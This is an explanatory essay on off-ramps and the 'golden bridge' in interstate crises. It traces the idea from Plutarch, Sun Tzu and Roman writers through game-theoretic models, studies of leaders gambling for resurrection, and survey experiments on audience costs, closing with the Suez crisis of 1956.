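# Face-saving off-ramps and the golden bridge in crises between states

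## What an off-ramp is and where the golden bridge comes from

An off-ramp, or exit, is a set of terms, words or gestures that lets a state stop a confrontation without losing more than it can accept. The golden bridge is an older image for the same idea, in which the winning side leaves a beaten opponent a way to retreat so that the opponent does not fight to the end.

In 480 BC, the Greek fleet had just beaten the navy of the Persian king Xerxes at Salamis, near Athens, and his army was deep in Greece. Its quickest way home was a bridge of boats across the Hellespont, the strait between Europe and Asia. The Greeks could destroy the bridge and trap him, or leave it standing and let him go. In Plutarch's biography *Themistocles* (1914 translation), the Athenian commander Themistocles proposes destroying it, though only to sound out his colleague Aristides. Aristides objects that Xerxes has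 so far watched the war in comfort from under a golden parasol, but if trapped he "will dare all things", take charge in person and correct his earlier mistakes. He suggests building Xerxes a second bridge beside the first instead.

Themistocles then sent the king a warning that the Greeks meant to break the bridge, and promised to delay them while he escaped. Xerxes hurried home, leaving part of his army under the general Mardonius, and the Greeks had to risk everything to beat it at Plataea the next year. Plutarch took this as proof that leaving the bridge was wise, since even part of the Persian force was so dangerous. The proof is weak, because a larger army cut off from home might have starved. Plutarch was also writing some six centuries after the event, and Herodotus, who lived much closer to it, attributes a similar argument to the Spartan commander Eurybiades. The speech is therefore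 better evidence of how Greeks reasoned about a trapped enemy than of what was said at the time.

In the terms of modern crisis studies, the Greeks were the coercer, the state that makes a threat to change another's behaviour, and Persia was the target, the state under threat. A target is cornered when it believes that every available retreat is worse than a risky escalation. A cornered government may be able to withdraw its forces but have no way to do so that preserves its face, meaning its standing with its public, its rivals at home and other states, which openly backing down can damage. A government gambles for resurrection when it escalates against long odds because ordinary defeat would already be ruinous.

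### Sun Tzu's outlet

*The Art of War*, a Chinese treatise that tradition attributes to the general Sun Tzu and dates to about 500 BC, advises, "When you surround an army, leave an outlet free" (Lionel Giles's translation, Standard Ebooks edition). The next sentence warns against pressing a desperate enemy too hard.

Sun Tzu gives the reasoning four chapters later, in a passage about the general's own troops. He defines desperate ground as ground on which an army can save itself only by fighting without delay, and he wants the general to lead his men onto it deliberately. Soldiers with no escape lose their fear, hold firm and obey without waiting for orders, so the general burns his boats and breaks his cooking pots. Leaving the enemy an outlet and burning one's own boats both assume that men fight less hard when they can run. Sun Tzu also tells a general on hemmed-in ground to block any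 way of retreat himself, so a coercer who leaves a gap cannot count on the other side to use it.

Giles's notes include the cases Chinese commentators used to illustrate the rule. In AD 945 a much larger army of Khitans, a people from the northern steppe, surrounded a Chinese force in bare country. The wells ran dry, and the men squeezed lumps of mud for moisture. Their general, Fu Yen-ch'ing, declared that it was better to die for the country than to go into captivity, and his cavalry charged out of a sandstorm and routed the besiegers. The story is weak evidence for the rule, since commentators had every reason to remember the desperate armies that won and forget the ones that lost.

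The outlet was also a trick. Tu Mu, a ninth-century commentator, explained that it was meant to make the enemy believe there was a road to safety, so that he would not fight with the courage of despair. In the Standard Ebooks edition, Tu Mu adds, "After that, you may crush him."

Writers on present-day crises have kept the psychology but left out the massacre. The German Marshall Fund's *The Return of Classical Strategy*, a commentary on the US–Iran war of 2026, discusses Sun Tzu's passage on desperate ground, which it calls "death ground". It argues that leaders who think defeat threatens the regime may find risks reasonable that look irrational from outside, and that pressure meant to deter them can harden their resolve instead. Sun Tzu was advising generals on how to drive their own armies to fight, and the commentary turns his advice into a warning about the enemy. The inference is fair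 but harder to apply, because a general can see whether a mountain pass is clear, while Washington had to guess what Tehran believed. The commentary leaves open whether Iran had reached that point.

### How a road became a golden bridge

Many people know the idea from the sentence *Build your opponent a golden bridge to retreat across*, which quotation websites such as Past Wisdom credit to Sun Tzu. The sentence does not appear in Giles's translation. *Revisiting Ury's Golden Bridge*, a post on the blog of the legal publisher Wolters Kluwer, reports that the phrase did not turn up in other translations either.

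The image more likely comes from Rome, although the Roman writers described a road rather than a bridge. Frontinus's *Strategemata*, a collection of military examples from the late first century AD, reports that Scipio Africanus, the general who defeated Hannibal, used to say that one should give the enemy a road to flee by, and even build it for him. Vegetius repeated the maxim in a handbook of about AD 390 that shaped European military thinking for more than a thousand years. The Latin in the medieval anthology reproduced in The Electronic Manipulus florum's *Milicia k* still has *viam*, a road. In the English version, *The Military Institutions of the Romans (De Re Militari)*, Scipio instead recommends that "a golden bridge should be made for a flying enemy". That wording comes from Lieutenant John Clarke's translation, published in 1767, according to the introduction to Vegetius's *De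 Re Militari (Roman Military Institutions)*.

Clarke was probably attributing a proverb of his own time to Scipio. Spanish already had a version with a silver bridge. OnCuba News quotes Don Quixote shouting that he is not one of those who would make a silver bridge for a fleeing enemy. It also notes that Melchor de Santa Cruz, a collector of sayings from Toledo, credited the maxim to Gonzalo Fernández de Córdoba (1453–1515), the Spanish commander known as the Gran Capitán. It remains unclear who first changed the road in the saying to a bridge.

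Like Tu Mu, Roman writers mostly valued the exit because it made the enemy easier to kill. Vegetius explains that men with room to escape think only of flight and throw away their weapons, so their pursuers can cut them down without danger. In six of the ten entries in Frontinus's chapter on letting the enemy escape, the victor slaughters the men who flee. Hannibal trapped a Roman army at Lake Trasimene, and when it fought back furiously, he opened his ranks and destroyed the Romans as they ran.

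In a contrasting entry in that chapter, Pyrrhus, king of Epirus, advised against pressing hard on a fleeing enemy, partly because an enemy who knew that the victor would not try to destroy him would withdraw more readily the next time. Pyrrhus had seen that a golden bridge is useless if the victor is known for killing people who cross it. He wanted to protect what is now called assurance, the coercer's promise not to punish a target that complies.

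By the end of the nineteenth century the phrase was being used outside warfare. In the 1895 revision of his *Dictionary of Phrase and Fable*, Brewer explained "bridge of gold" as enabling a man to retreat from a false position without loss of dignity.

William Ury, the American negotiation specialist, built on this meaning in *Getting Past No* (1991), where the golden bridge is the fourth of five steps for dealing with an uncooperative counterpart. Ury argues that pushing the other side reminds them that the proposal is yours, ignores what they still need, and makes it harder for them to agree without seeming to give in. He advises negotiators to draw the other side along instead, and to "reframe a retreat from their position as an advance toward a better solution" (quoted by Wolters Kluwer).

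Sun Tzu and Ury both thought that pressure without an exit stiffens resistance, so the Wolters Kluwer post overstates their difference when it calls their ideas polar opposites. They differ on what happens to whoever takes the exit. In Tu Mu's commentary on Sun Tzu, the enemy is killed while escaping, whereas in Ury's version the other side ends up better off than when it started. That may be impossible for a state that is losing a war, in which case an exit can only make its loss smaller.

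### Burning one's own bridge

Thomas Schelling, the American economist who shaped the modern theory of threats, examined the opposite move, burning your own bridge, in *Arms and Influence* (1966). *Bridge Burning and Escape Routes* (Pecorino 2018) quotes the passage. If an enemy thinks you will retreat across a bridge behind you, he may keep advancing. If you burn the bridge, you can only stand and fight, and "he has a new calculation to make". You give up the option to retreat in order to change his mind, but if he advances anyway, you have turned a possible defeat into a total one.

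Pecorino set the two strategies side by side in a mathematical model of a contest. Two players spend effort, X₁ and X₂, and player 1 wins with probability

p = aX₁ʳ / (aX₁ʳ + X₂ʳ)

where *a* tilts the contest towards one player and *r* measures how sharply extra effort improves the odds. Each player's stake is the prize for winning plus the loss from defeat, and the player with more at stake fights harder. Burning a bridge means raising one's own loss from defeat. Leaving an escape route means lowering the opponent's.

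Suppose that each side gains 100 by winning and loses 100 by losing, with *a* and *r* both equal to 1. Pecorino's formulas then give these results for player 2, who can either raise her own loss to 150 or cut her opponent's to 50:

| Player 2's move | Her chance of winning | Her expected result | Opponent's expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% | −50 | −50 |
| Burns her own bridge | 56% | −73 | −60 |
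| Leaves the opponent an exit | 57% | −35 | −22 |

A player improves her odds both by burning her own bridge and by leaving her opponent an exit. But burning the bridge leaves her worse off, because she spends more effort and has more to lose. Leaving the exit makes both players better off, because the opponent has less to fear from defeat and so fights less hard. Pecorino proves that this holds in general as long as both sides fight.

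Burning bridges can still help player 2 if it makes her opponent give up before the fight starts, which in the model can happen only if *r* is greater than 1. If *r* is 1.5 and the contest is otherwise even, the opponent concedes once her stake is about 1.6 times his. She can reach that ratio by raising her stake or by shrinking his, but only raising her own exposes her to a worse defeat.

The model leaves out the hardest part of a real crisis, which is getting the opponent to trust the offer. In the model, Player 2 lowers her opponent's loss, and he sees and believes the change. A government weighing an adversary's offer has no such certainty, and if it suspects that the exit is a trap of the kind Tu Mu recommended, the offer does nothing to reassure it.

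States seldom burn real bridges, but they make public vows that work in a similar way. Pecorino gives the example of the young Cassius Clay, later Muhammad Ali, who said he boasted so much before a fight that he would have to leave town if he lost, and that this made him fight harder. A head of government who makes a public threat or commitment and then backs down faces a comparable political penalty, called an audience cost. Such vows are dangerous when both leaders have made them, because each has told the other that retreat is impossible, and if both meant it, neither has a way to stop.

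President John F. Kennedy warned against that outcome in a speech at American University on 10 June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. He had helped to end the crisis by secretly promising to remove American Jupiter missiles from Turkey. Nuclear powers, he said, should defend their vital interests but avoid confrontations that leave an adversary to choose between a humiliating retreat and a nuclear war. He said that forcing such a choice would show either that a government's policy was bankrupt or that it had a death wish for the whole world. Tu Mu's trick also fails against a nuclear power, which still has its missiles when it retreats, unlike the men Hannibal cut down after they had dropped their shields. An exit offered to a nuclear power therefore has to be real.

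### Appeasement, surrender and exile

An off-ramp differs from appeasement, though critics often equate the two. In appeasement, the threatened side hands over what the other demands, hoping it will ask for nothing more, as when Britain and France let Germany take the Sudetenland from Czechoslovakia at Munich in 1938. With an off-ramp, the target gives up the main thing in dispute, and the coercer gives something in return to make that bearable. Real settlements can blur the line, because what the coercer gives may itself be a substantial concession, so it helps to ask who ends up with what the two sides were fighting over.

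A coercer offers an off-ramp to a target that can still do serious damage, so it has a reason to make concessions. Surrender terms come later, once one side has lost the means or the will to go on.

Safe exile is closer to an off-ramp, and Pecorino uses it as an example of an escape route. He cites the argument, made in 2018, that Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela and Daniel Ortega of Nicaragua might be clinging to power because neither believed he could retire abroad without fear of arrest. He notes that prosecution at the International Criminal Court may be fully justified and still lead a dictator to shed more blood. But exile makes defeat less harmful only for the leader and perhaps his family. His generals and ministers stay behind, as does a public that may believe defeat would ruin the country, and they can keep fighting under someone else.

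## Why a losing government gambles, and what an exit changes

Wars often continue after the losing side's leaders privately conclude that they cannot win. Political scientists attribute much of this to a gap between the leader's interests and the country's. A leader who stops fighting may lose office, or worse, while other people suffer most of the harm if the war continues.

*Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (Downs and Rocke, 1994) presents a mathematical model in which a head of state is the public's agent but knows far more than the public about a foreign war. Voters cannot easily tell a bad decision from bad luck, so they judge by results and remove leaders who lose. The threat of removal discourages reckless leaders from starting wars. Once a war is going badly, however, it encourages leaders to gamble, because a leader who already expects to lose office has little more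 to fear from a bigger defeat.

Suppose a country will lose one province if it makes peace now. If it fights on, it has a one in ten chance of keeping the province and a nine in ten chance of losing three. The country should make peace, but its leader will lose power whether it loses one province or three, so only fighting on offers the leader a chance of staying in office. This is called gambling for resurrection, a phrase economists also use for insolvent banks whose owners make very risky loans because further losses fall on someone else.

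The public would do better if it could promise to forgive a leader who accepts a small defeat. But *Risky but Rational* (Goemans and Fey 2008) points out that voters cannot bind themselves to such a promise, because nothing stops them from removing the leader once the defeat has happened.

### Which governments gamble

Leaders who lose office can retire safely or be executed, so *Fighting for Survival* (Goemans 2000) sorts leaders by what happened to them after a war. Some stayed in power, some only lost office, and some lost office and then suffered exile, imprisonment or death. The book also separates moderate defeats from disastrous ones and divides governments into democracies, dictatorships and mixed regimes. In a mixed regime, several groups compete for power, but much of the population has no access to it.

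Only leaders of mixed regimes were likely to face exile, prison or death after a moderate defeat as well as a disastrous one. In *War and Punishment*, published the same year, Goemans argues that a democratic leader pulls out of a failing war to placate voters, and a dictator does so to keep his enemies at home from overthrowing him. The leader of a mixed regime gains little by stopping early, because if a small defeat already leads to prison, a larger one adds little to the punishment. Even a poor chance of victory is then worth taking. Goemans found that wars which mixed regimes were losing lasted longer than other wars and killed more soldiers on both sides.

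Cause and effect are hard to separate here because people have more reason to jail a leader who prolonged a hopeless war, so the punishment may partly result from the gamble. Comparing types of regime rather than individual leaders partly avoids this problem, but regimes also differ in other ways that could lengthen a war.

Later researchers found that whether a leader is punished for losing a war also depends on the leader's responsibility for it. Croco (2011), in *The Decider's Dilemma*, counted leaders as culpable if they were in office when the war began, or if they took over midway and had a political connection to a culpable predecessor. Domestic audiences punished only culpable leaders for losing. Croco and Weeks (2016), in *War Outcomes and Leader Tenure*, found that the result of a war affected a leader's survival in office only if the leader was culpable and the country's institutions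 made removal a real possibility.

In a doctoral dissertation on a random sample of civil wars between 1980 and 2010, Prorok found that wars under culpable leaders, whether rebel or government, were less likely to end or to produce concessions. They were also more likely to have extreme outcomes. We would expect both results if culpable leaders gamble.

Democracies gamble as well. *Political Life Cycles and Dispute Onset* (Valenzuela Correa and Smith, 2025) presents a model in which democratic leaders generally avoid disputes with other states but gamble when their risk of removal is unusually high. A coercer judging whether an opponent is likely to gamble should therefore look at what that leader faces after a defeat and treat regime type as a rough guide.

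An exit can therefore also work by changing what happens to the leader, even if it changes nothing about the territory or weapons in dispute. Debs and Goemans (2010) argue in *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War* that leaders concede more readily when losing office has milder consequences.

Some exits of this kind come from inside the losing country. A successor with no ties to the people who started the war can end it at less personal risk. A leader can also dismiss a minister. Quiroz Flores, Bäck and colleagues (2017) found that replacing the foreign minister shortened wars that ended in defeat, which they attribute to the minister taking some of the blame. They tested only how long the war lasted, so it is still a guess that the leader then suffers less politically.

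### Germany's submarine gamble

In January 1917, Germany decided to let its submarines sink merchant ships around Britain, including neutral ones, without warning. Its leaders knew this would probably bring the United States into the war. Goemans and Fey use the decision to illustrate a model in which leaders have no liking for danger and care only about staying in office.

In the model, a leader survives if more than half of the selectorate, the people whose support decides who governs, backs him. His chance of survival at a war outcome *x* is approximately

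u(x) = Φ[√n (s(x) − ½)]

where *n* is the size of the selectorate, *s(x)* is the probability that any one member supports him, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The curve is S-shaped. A slightly better outcome barely helps a leader who is far below the halfway line or comfortably above it, but near the line it can decide whether he survives. A leader heading for a result below the line therefore prefers a gamble to the same result on average, and a leader above the line prefers certainty.

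The model also implies that an acceptable exit exists only if the shares the two leaders need to survive in office add up to no more than the whole stake. Suppose two countries are dividing a stake worth 1, and the winning leader needs half of it to survive while the losing leader needs two-thirds. No division can save both. If the losing side is heading for a share of 0.2, its leader will almost certainly fall. A gamble with the same average, a 30% chance of two-thirds and a 70% chance of nothing, gives him nearly a 30% chance of survival if the selectorate is large. The winning leader could prevent that gamble only by conceding so much that he would lose his own office, so he lets it go ahead. If the losing leader needed only 40% of the stake, both could survive, and the winner would offer a settlement that the loser would accept.

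Goemans and Fey argue that no division of the stakes could save both the German and British governments. Germany's rulers refused the political reforms that the growing working class wanted, and hoped to reward it instead with annexed land and money taken from Germany's enemies. They believed that a peace without gains would bring down the monarchy. British leaders could reward their workers by extending the vote, and they expected to win.

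On 19 December 1916, the new British prime minister, David Lloyd George, publicly demanded "complete restitution, full reparation, effectual guarantees". The main guarantee was the destruction of Prussian militarism, which meant removing from power the German leaders he was addressing. British leaders knew that Germany would refuse, and they knew about the threat from its submarines.

The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, had long resisted the submarine campaign as a bet with the country's existence at stake. When he asked what would happen if the admirals were wrong, the Admiralty asked him what position he expected to be in by autumn, with Germany exhausted and begging for peace. Field Marshal Paul von Hindenburg wrote on 8 January, "We count upon war with America". The emperor approved the campaign the next day, and the United States entered the war in April. By the end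 of 1918, Germany had lost the war and the monarchy had fallen.

Goemans and Fey picked the case for its importance and accept that it cannot replace a test on many wars. The campaign can also be read as an optimistic plan rather than a desperate bet, at least for anyone who believed the navy's promise to weaken Britain enough to force it into talks before American power could make a difference. The Admiralty's reply to Bethmann Hollweg counts against that reading, because the Admiralty defended the campaign by saying there was no alternative and did not vouch for its success.

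A golden bridge can require more concessions than the side that expects to win will make. Britain expected to win, so it chose to face Germany's submarines rather than offer terms that Germany's rulers could have survived.

### Loss aversion as a rival explanation

A losing government may gamble even if its leaders don't fear for their jobs, because people often take risks to avoid a certain loss. According to prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what they have now. In one of their experiments, 92% of respondents preferred an 80% chance of losing 4,000 to a certain loss of 3,000, although the gamble's average loss was higher, at 3,200. When the same sums were gains, 80% took the certain 3,000.

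Loss aversion means only that a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. In prospect theory, the willingness to gamble comes from a related effect, in which each further unit of loss hurts less than the one before. A government that still compares its position with what it held before the crisis may accept very long odds to get back there, because a heavier defeat feels only a little worse than the one it already faces.

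Prospect theory fits Germany in 1917 about as well as the explanation based on keeping office. The comparisons between leaders favour the latter, because nothing in prospect theory implies that leaders of mixed regimes feel losses differently from dictators. Prospect theory can explain why a new leader finds it easier to stop, since a newcomer may start from a different reference point, but it does not predict that the public will punish one leader and spare another. Kahneman and Tversky also asked individuals about hypothetical money, which is a different situation from a cabinet arguing about a war.

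Both explanations can be true of the same government, but they call for different exits. A leader afraid of prison needs protection at home, while one who cannot bear a loss needs something else to compare the outcome with, such as the losses another year of war would have brought.

### How much an exit has to be worth

The following example uses invented numbers to illustrate how large an exit should be. A government has started a crisis and is now losing it. If it escalates, it has a 20% chance of gaining 50 and an 80% chance of losing 80, so escalation is worth

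0.2 × 50 − 0.8 × 80 = −54.

If the government retreats, it loses 30 in substance and another 40 in face, for a total of −70. It escalates because the −54 it expects from escalation is less bad. No psychological quirk is needed to explain this choice. If retreat involved no loss of face, the government would lose only 30 by retreating, and it would do so.

Now the coercer offers an exit worth *b* to the government. Retreating is then worth −70 + *b*, which beats the gamble once *b* exceeds 16. The coercer could provide all of that value by helping the government save face, without conceding anything of substance.

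A more generous exit would work too, but it has a cost that shows up earlier, when the government is deciding whether to start the crisis at all. Suppose it expects a 60% chance of gaining 30 and a 40% chance of ending up cornered. If it also expects to find an exit large enough to take, then starting the crisis is worth

0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × (−70 + b) = −10 + 0.4b.

This is positive once *b* exceeds 25. A government that counts on an exit worth 30 will start a crisis it would otherwise avoid. Only exits worth between 16 and 25 stop the escalation without making the crisis worth starting.

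If the gamble's odds rise from 20% to 40%, escalation is worth −28, and the exit must exceed 42 to be the better choice. The limit is 25, so no safe exit is left.

| Odds that the gamble succeeds | Exit expected | What the cornered government does | Value of starting the crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | None | Escalates | −3.6 |
| 20% | 20 | Takes the exit | −2 |
| 20% | 30 | Takes the exit | +2 |
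| 40% | None | Escalates | +6.8 |
| 40% | 45 | Takes the exit | +8 |

At 40% odds, the government can expect to gain 6.8 by starting the crisis even if the coercer offers no exit, because it can fall back on a fairly good gamble once cornered. An exit barely above 42 adds little to the temptation, since the government values it about as much as the gamble it gives up. The coercer would do better to make the original challenge less promising. If stronger defences cut the chance of the early gain from 60% to below about 48%, the government could no longer expect to gain by starting the crisis, even with an exit just large enough to prevent escalation.

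The safe range disappears once the gamble's odds pass about 27%. A coercer would therefore have to know whether the other government puts its chances at 20% or 30%, and intelligence services can rarely estimate an opponent's beliefs that precisely. The example suggests that a coercer should offer enough to beat the gamble and be wary of offering much more, but it is less useful for setting the exact amount.

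Prospect theory shifts both limits. Under the formulas Tversky and Kahneman fitted to a typical subject's choices in 1992, an exit must be worth about 26 to stop the gamble at 20% odds, but more than about 55 to make the crisis worth starting. Someone who weighs losses this way is harder to persuade out of a losing position and also more reluctant to risk getting into one.

### What the models leave out

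In Pecorino's contest model, leaving the opponent an exit made both players better off whenever they fought. The model cannot show exits inviting challenges, because leaving the other side alone does not protect a player. If he stays out while the other enters, he still suffers the full loss from defeat. Making defeat less harmful can therefore make him more willing to concede, whereas in the worked example it also makes the government more willing to start a challenge.

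Pecorino's players also choose how much effort to exert and cannot trade a certain result for a riskier one. In his model a small exit helps a little, whereas in the worked example an exit has no effect until it is large enough to change the government's decision, so a coercer who offers 15 when 17 is needed gains nothing.

Pecorino notes that his contest happens only once. If the two sides may meet again, an enemy who escapes can return, which lowers the value of winning now. That concern would explain why Sun Tzu's commentators wanted to kill the men who took the way out. A government that has just backed down may likewise rearm.

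Governments have tried closing an exit to discourage future wrongdoing. In a 2014 draft paper, Krcmaric contrasts Idi Amin of Uganda, who fled in 1979 and lived comfortably in Saudi Arabia until his death, with Muammar Gaddafi of Libya, who fought to the death in 2011 although several states had offered him sanctuary. The arrest of Augusto Pinochet, the former dictator of Chile, in London in 1998 showed other rulers that exile might not protect them. Krcmaric found that after that arrest, leaders culpable for atrocities went into exile less often, and civil wars under them lasted longer. Advocates of prosecution hope that rulers who expect no comfortable retirement will commit fewer crimes. If they are right, closing the exit deters some atrocities but also prolongs wars, and the length of a war is much easier to measure than the number of atrocities deterred.

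The worked example and Pecorino's model both treat each side as a single decision-maker, although the evidence from Goemans and Croco is about leaders whose interests differ from their country's. An exit worth 20 to the nation may be worth nothing to a president who expects to go to prison after accepting it. Neither calculation subtracts what the coercer loses by granting the exit, which was decisive for Britain in 1916. Both also assume the target trusts the offer.

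The 40 for lost face is the most artificial number in the example. In a real crisis, the loss depends on who sees the retreat, what the government promised beforehand, and how it can describe the outcome at home. The coercer can influence some of these.

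## How a government can back down without losing face

A leader who gives way in a crisis can lose face at home because people resent what the country gave up, or because they resent the leader for breaking a vow not to give it up. The penalty for breaking the vow is the audience cost. If it is large, a cornered government needs an excuse for breaking its word, but if it is small, the terms of the settlement matter more than the excuse.

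*Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) models a crisis as a war of attrition, a contest in which both sides keep taking losses until one gives up. At each moment a leader can attack, back down or escalate, and the penalty for backing down grows as the public confrontation continues. Voters, rival ministers or a politburo may impose that penalty, so autocrats can face it too.

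Suppose a leader can concede on the first day without a political penalty and values war at −40. Each further day of public threats adds 5 to the penalty for backing down. After eight days, backing down is as bad as war, and after that the leader would rather fight. If the rival's penalty grows by only 2 a day, the rival can still concede on day eight for a loss of 16, and should do so. But if both penalties grow by 5 a day, after day eight both leaders would rather fight than back down. They then go to war, although either would have preferred to concede at the start.

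An excuse reduces the penalty for backing down. If a mediator's proposal lowers it by 20, the penalty on day ten falls from 50 to 30, and a leader who had seemed unable to back down can do so until day twelve. But the leader's threats also become less convincing to a rival who knows that a good excuse is available. A state making threats would therefore like its target to have an excuse while appearing to have none itself.

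### Testing the penalty in surveys

Audience costs are hard to observe in real crises because leaders who expect a heavy penalty avoid threats they might have to drop. Researchers have therefore used survey experiments, in which they describe an invented crisis, vary one detail at random, and compare people's answers.

In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, Tomz (2007) asked more than a thousand American adults about a country that had invaded its neighbour. Some read that the US president had stayed out. Others read that the president had threatened to push the invaders out and then sent no troops. The invader won in both versions, but disapproval of the president was about 16 percentage points higher after the empty threat. The penalty appeared across a wide range of conditions and grew with escalation, so a president who used force half-heartedly and then backed down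 faced more disapproval than one who backed down after only making threats.

Trager and Vavreck ran two large experiments on representative samples for *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* (2011), and measured approval of the president after every way a crisis could end, including war. They found that a president can lose so much approval by backing down that he would rather fight a war he will not win. Goemans had found a similar incentive among leaders who expected prison after any defeat, but in these experiments the prospect of losing approval was enough.

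It is less clear what respondents object to. If they dislike broken promises in general, they should also punish a president who promises to stay out of a war and then joins it. In *Backing Out Or Backing In?* (2015), Levy and colleagues found that they did, though less than they punished a president who dropped a threat. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022) reports a repeat of the experiment in the summer of 2021, which again found a penalty for dropping a threat but this time none for joining a war after promising to stay out.

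Maryland Today's *Freedom to Flip-Flop* describes a real reversal that fits the later result. Donald Trump announced that American troops would leave Syria, then changed his mind, and Croco and two colleagues argued that the reversal did not hurt him politically. But he went from withdrawing troops to keeping them there, so the episode is little evidence of what happens to a leader who threatens force and then retreats.

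Some people punish a leader for making a threat at all. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, separated reactions to a leader's belligerence from reactions to inconsistency, and found that respondents penalised both. Different kinds of respondents weighed the two differently. A leader whose supporters disliked the threat from the start needs less of an excuse to drop it.

Reputation may matter less than the theory assumes. *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (Duck of Minerva, 2019) reports that American respondents also disapprove of foreign leaders who back down. Americans have little reason to protect another country's reputation, so they may be judging the leader's competence. The article argues that this biases the standard experiment towards finding audience costs, because a president who threatens and then retreats looks less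 capable than one who never got involved. The president loses approval whether the public cares about reputation or competence, but if it cares about competence, the president needs an excuse that makes the retreat look like good judgement.

### Excuses that soften the penalty

A government can cite new information to justify backing down. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz tested this in *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (2012), a survey experiment in which an American president makes a threat and does not carry it out. It found that audience costs "shrink dramatically" when the president can point to new information that made retreat prudent (wording from an earlier version, quoted in Snyder and Borghard, *The Cost of Empty Threats*, 2011). *Backing Out Or Backing In?* confirmed the effect and found that new information helped presidents who dropped a threat more than it helped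 those who joined a war they had promised to avoid.

Governments have used the excuse of new information in practice. Snyder and Borghard mention that the Reagan administration backed away from a threat against Nicaragua after realising that the Soviet Union was not sending MiG fighters there. In 2019 Trump called off a strike on Iran, saying he had decided to attack and then received new intelligence. Researchers writing for Good Authority noted that this closely matched the scenario in their experiment, and suggested that he could avoid a backlash in the same way again. They also pointed out that their experiment left out the reactions of Congress, the news media and foreign audiences. Others usually respond to a real president's explanation, and an opponent who can show that the "new" information was old may make things worse.

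A president can also say that retreat serves the national interest. In *Is There a Trump Effect?* (2019), Evers, Fisher and Schaaf compared Trump with Barack Obama and found that this justification reduced the penalty both men faced for backing down.

A leader can also do something milder than what was threatened, such as imposing sanctions after threatening military force. In *Backing up, not backing down* (2019), Lin-Greenberg calls this "backing up" and found that leaders who did it faced less public disapproval than leaders who did nothing. The coercer can therefore help the target back down, while giving up little itself, by letting the target take a limited final step and not retaliating. The risk is that the step does more damage than either side intended.

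### What Chinese respondents would forgive

Most of these experiments asked Americans about American presidents, who are usually the coercers. In 2015 Kai Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston ran one in China about a hypothetical conflict with Japan (*Can China Back Down?*, 2017). They measured support for a Chinese leader who made concessions and tested whether five accounts of the retreat changed that support.

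Four of the five versions raised approval above the baseline. In these, the leader promised economic sanctions instead of force, appealed to China's identity as a peaceful nation, cited the damage that conflict would do to the country's development, or accepted mediation by the United Nations. In the fifth, the leader backed down in the face of American military threats, and approval fell below the baseline, especially among nationalists and people with hawkish views.

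The result is awkward for a coercer, because a threat may persuade a government that it should retreat but also take away the explanations it could have given at home. Boasting about the threat afterwards would presumably make this worse. Quek and Johnston caution that the problem arises only if public opinion constrains Chinese leaders, which a survey cannot establish. Some respondents may also have hesitated to criticise a leader, even an imaginary one.

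*A Glimpse Into Chinese Nationalism* (The Diplomat, 2014) reports an opinion poll that suggests the Chinese public leaves its government some room to back down. Just over 57% of respondents approved of negotiating a compromise in maritime disputes, and 61% approved of submitting the disputes to UN arbitration. Only 41% thought sending troops should be an option in a crisis over the Senkaku or Diaoyu Islands, which Japan controls and China claims.

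Tønnesson (2023), in *When and How China De-escalates in Crises*, studied three decades of crises in the South China Sea and elsewhere, and argues that China tends to back down amid heavy rhetoric when a major clash is likely. The rhetoric may reassure people at home, but it can alarm other governments. *Chinese Nationalism, PRC Resolve, and Crisis Escalation* reports a survey of Indo-Pacific experts, who considered a crisis before and after Beijing issued a public threat, led a wave of online outrage and permitted street protests. Afterwards, the experts thought China more likely to use force and less likely to back down, and they favoured responses that generally ran against Beijing's interests.

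### What the opponent can do

The coercer can also make the target's retreat easier to defend. Quek's *Untying Hands* (2021) examines how a state can try to give its opponent back "the freedom to concede". Quek ran experiments on a counterthreat, a reassurance and an appeal to norms that presents backing down as the proper thing to do. He found that such moves can reduce both the public penalty for backing down and the damage people think it does to the country's reputation.

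The success of counterthreats is hard to reconcile with the Chinese experiment, in which American threats made retreat more politically damaging. The results may differ because of who made the threat. A warning from the other party to a dispute lets a leader say that fighting has become too dangerous, while a warning from a third power that is China's rival may look like bullying. Neither experiment settles this, so a government would be unwise to assume that its threat will also give the target an excuse to back down, and offering reassurance is less risky.

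People also judge whether a settlement is fair. In *A Preference for War* (2016), Gottfried and Trager found that a leader is sometimes most popular when the two sides split the disputed good equally. That could make an equal split easier to defend at home than terms that give the country more. They also found that belligerent language from a foreign leader makes a compromise look imposed by the enemy, which shifts domestic incentives towards war. A coercer can therefore spoil a reasonable offer with such language, and it loses little by moderating its tone unless its own public wants to hear the threats.

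### Leaders who failed to carry out their threats

The experiments show that people dislike empty threats when a researcher describes one to them. Snyder and Borghard looked for the same reaction in real crises since 1945 and found hardly any, even though they chose the cases that should have been easiest for the theory to explain.

The clearest ultimatum came during the Suez crisis of 1956. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, had nationalised the Suez Canal, and Britain and France secretly arranged for Israel to invade Egypt so that they would have a pretext to intervene. The two governments then gave the Egyptian and Israeli armies 12 hours to withdraw from the canal and demanded that Egypt let British and French troops occupy positions along it. Nasser refused. British and French forces bombed Egyptian airfields and took a small area at the canal's northern end. They stopped on 6 November,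 after the United States threatened to deny Britain the credit it needed to support the pound.

The British public did not punish its prime minister, Anthony Eden, for accepting a ceasefire in the Suez crisis. Before the crisis came to a head, 49% of people opposed giving Egypt an ultimatum and 34% supported it. A few days after the ceasefire, 53% agreed with Eden's handling of the situation. In December, 53% thought it had been right to accept the ceasefire, and 34% thought the operation should have continued. Eden resigned in January because of his health, though some hawkish Conservatives may have gently pushed him, and his party increased its majority at the next election. Satisfaction with the French prime minister, Guy Mollet, rose from 29% before the crisis to 39% the following March.

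Snyder and Borghard conclude that voters cared about the policy and were glad to see it end. The polling supports them, but Eden also had an excuse in his deference to President Eisenhower, which Snyder and Borghard list as an example of saving face by bowing to the opinion of a neutral party. We therefore cannot tell from Suez whether the British public was indifferent to the broken threat or accepted American pressure as a good enough reason to break it.

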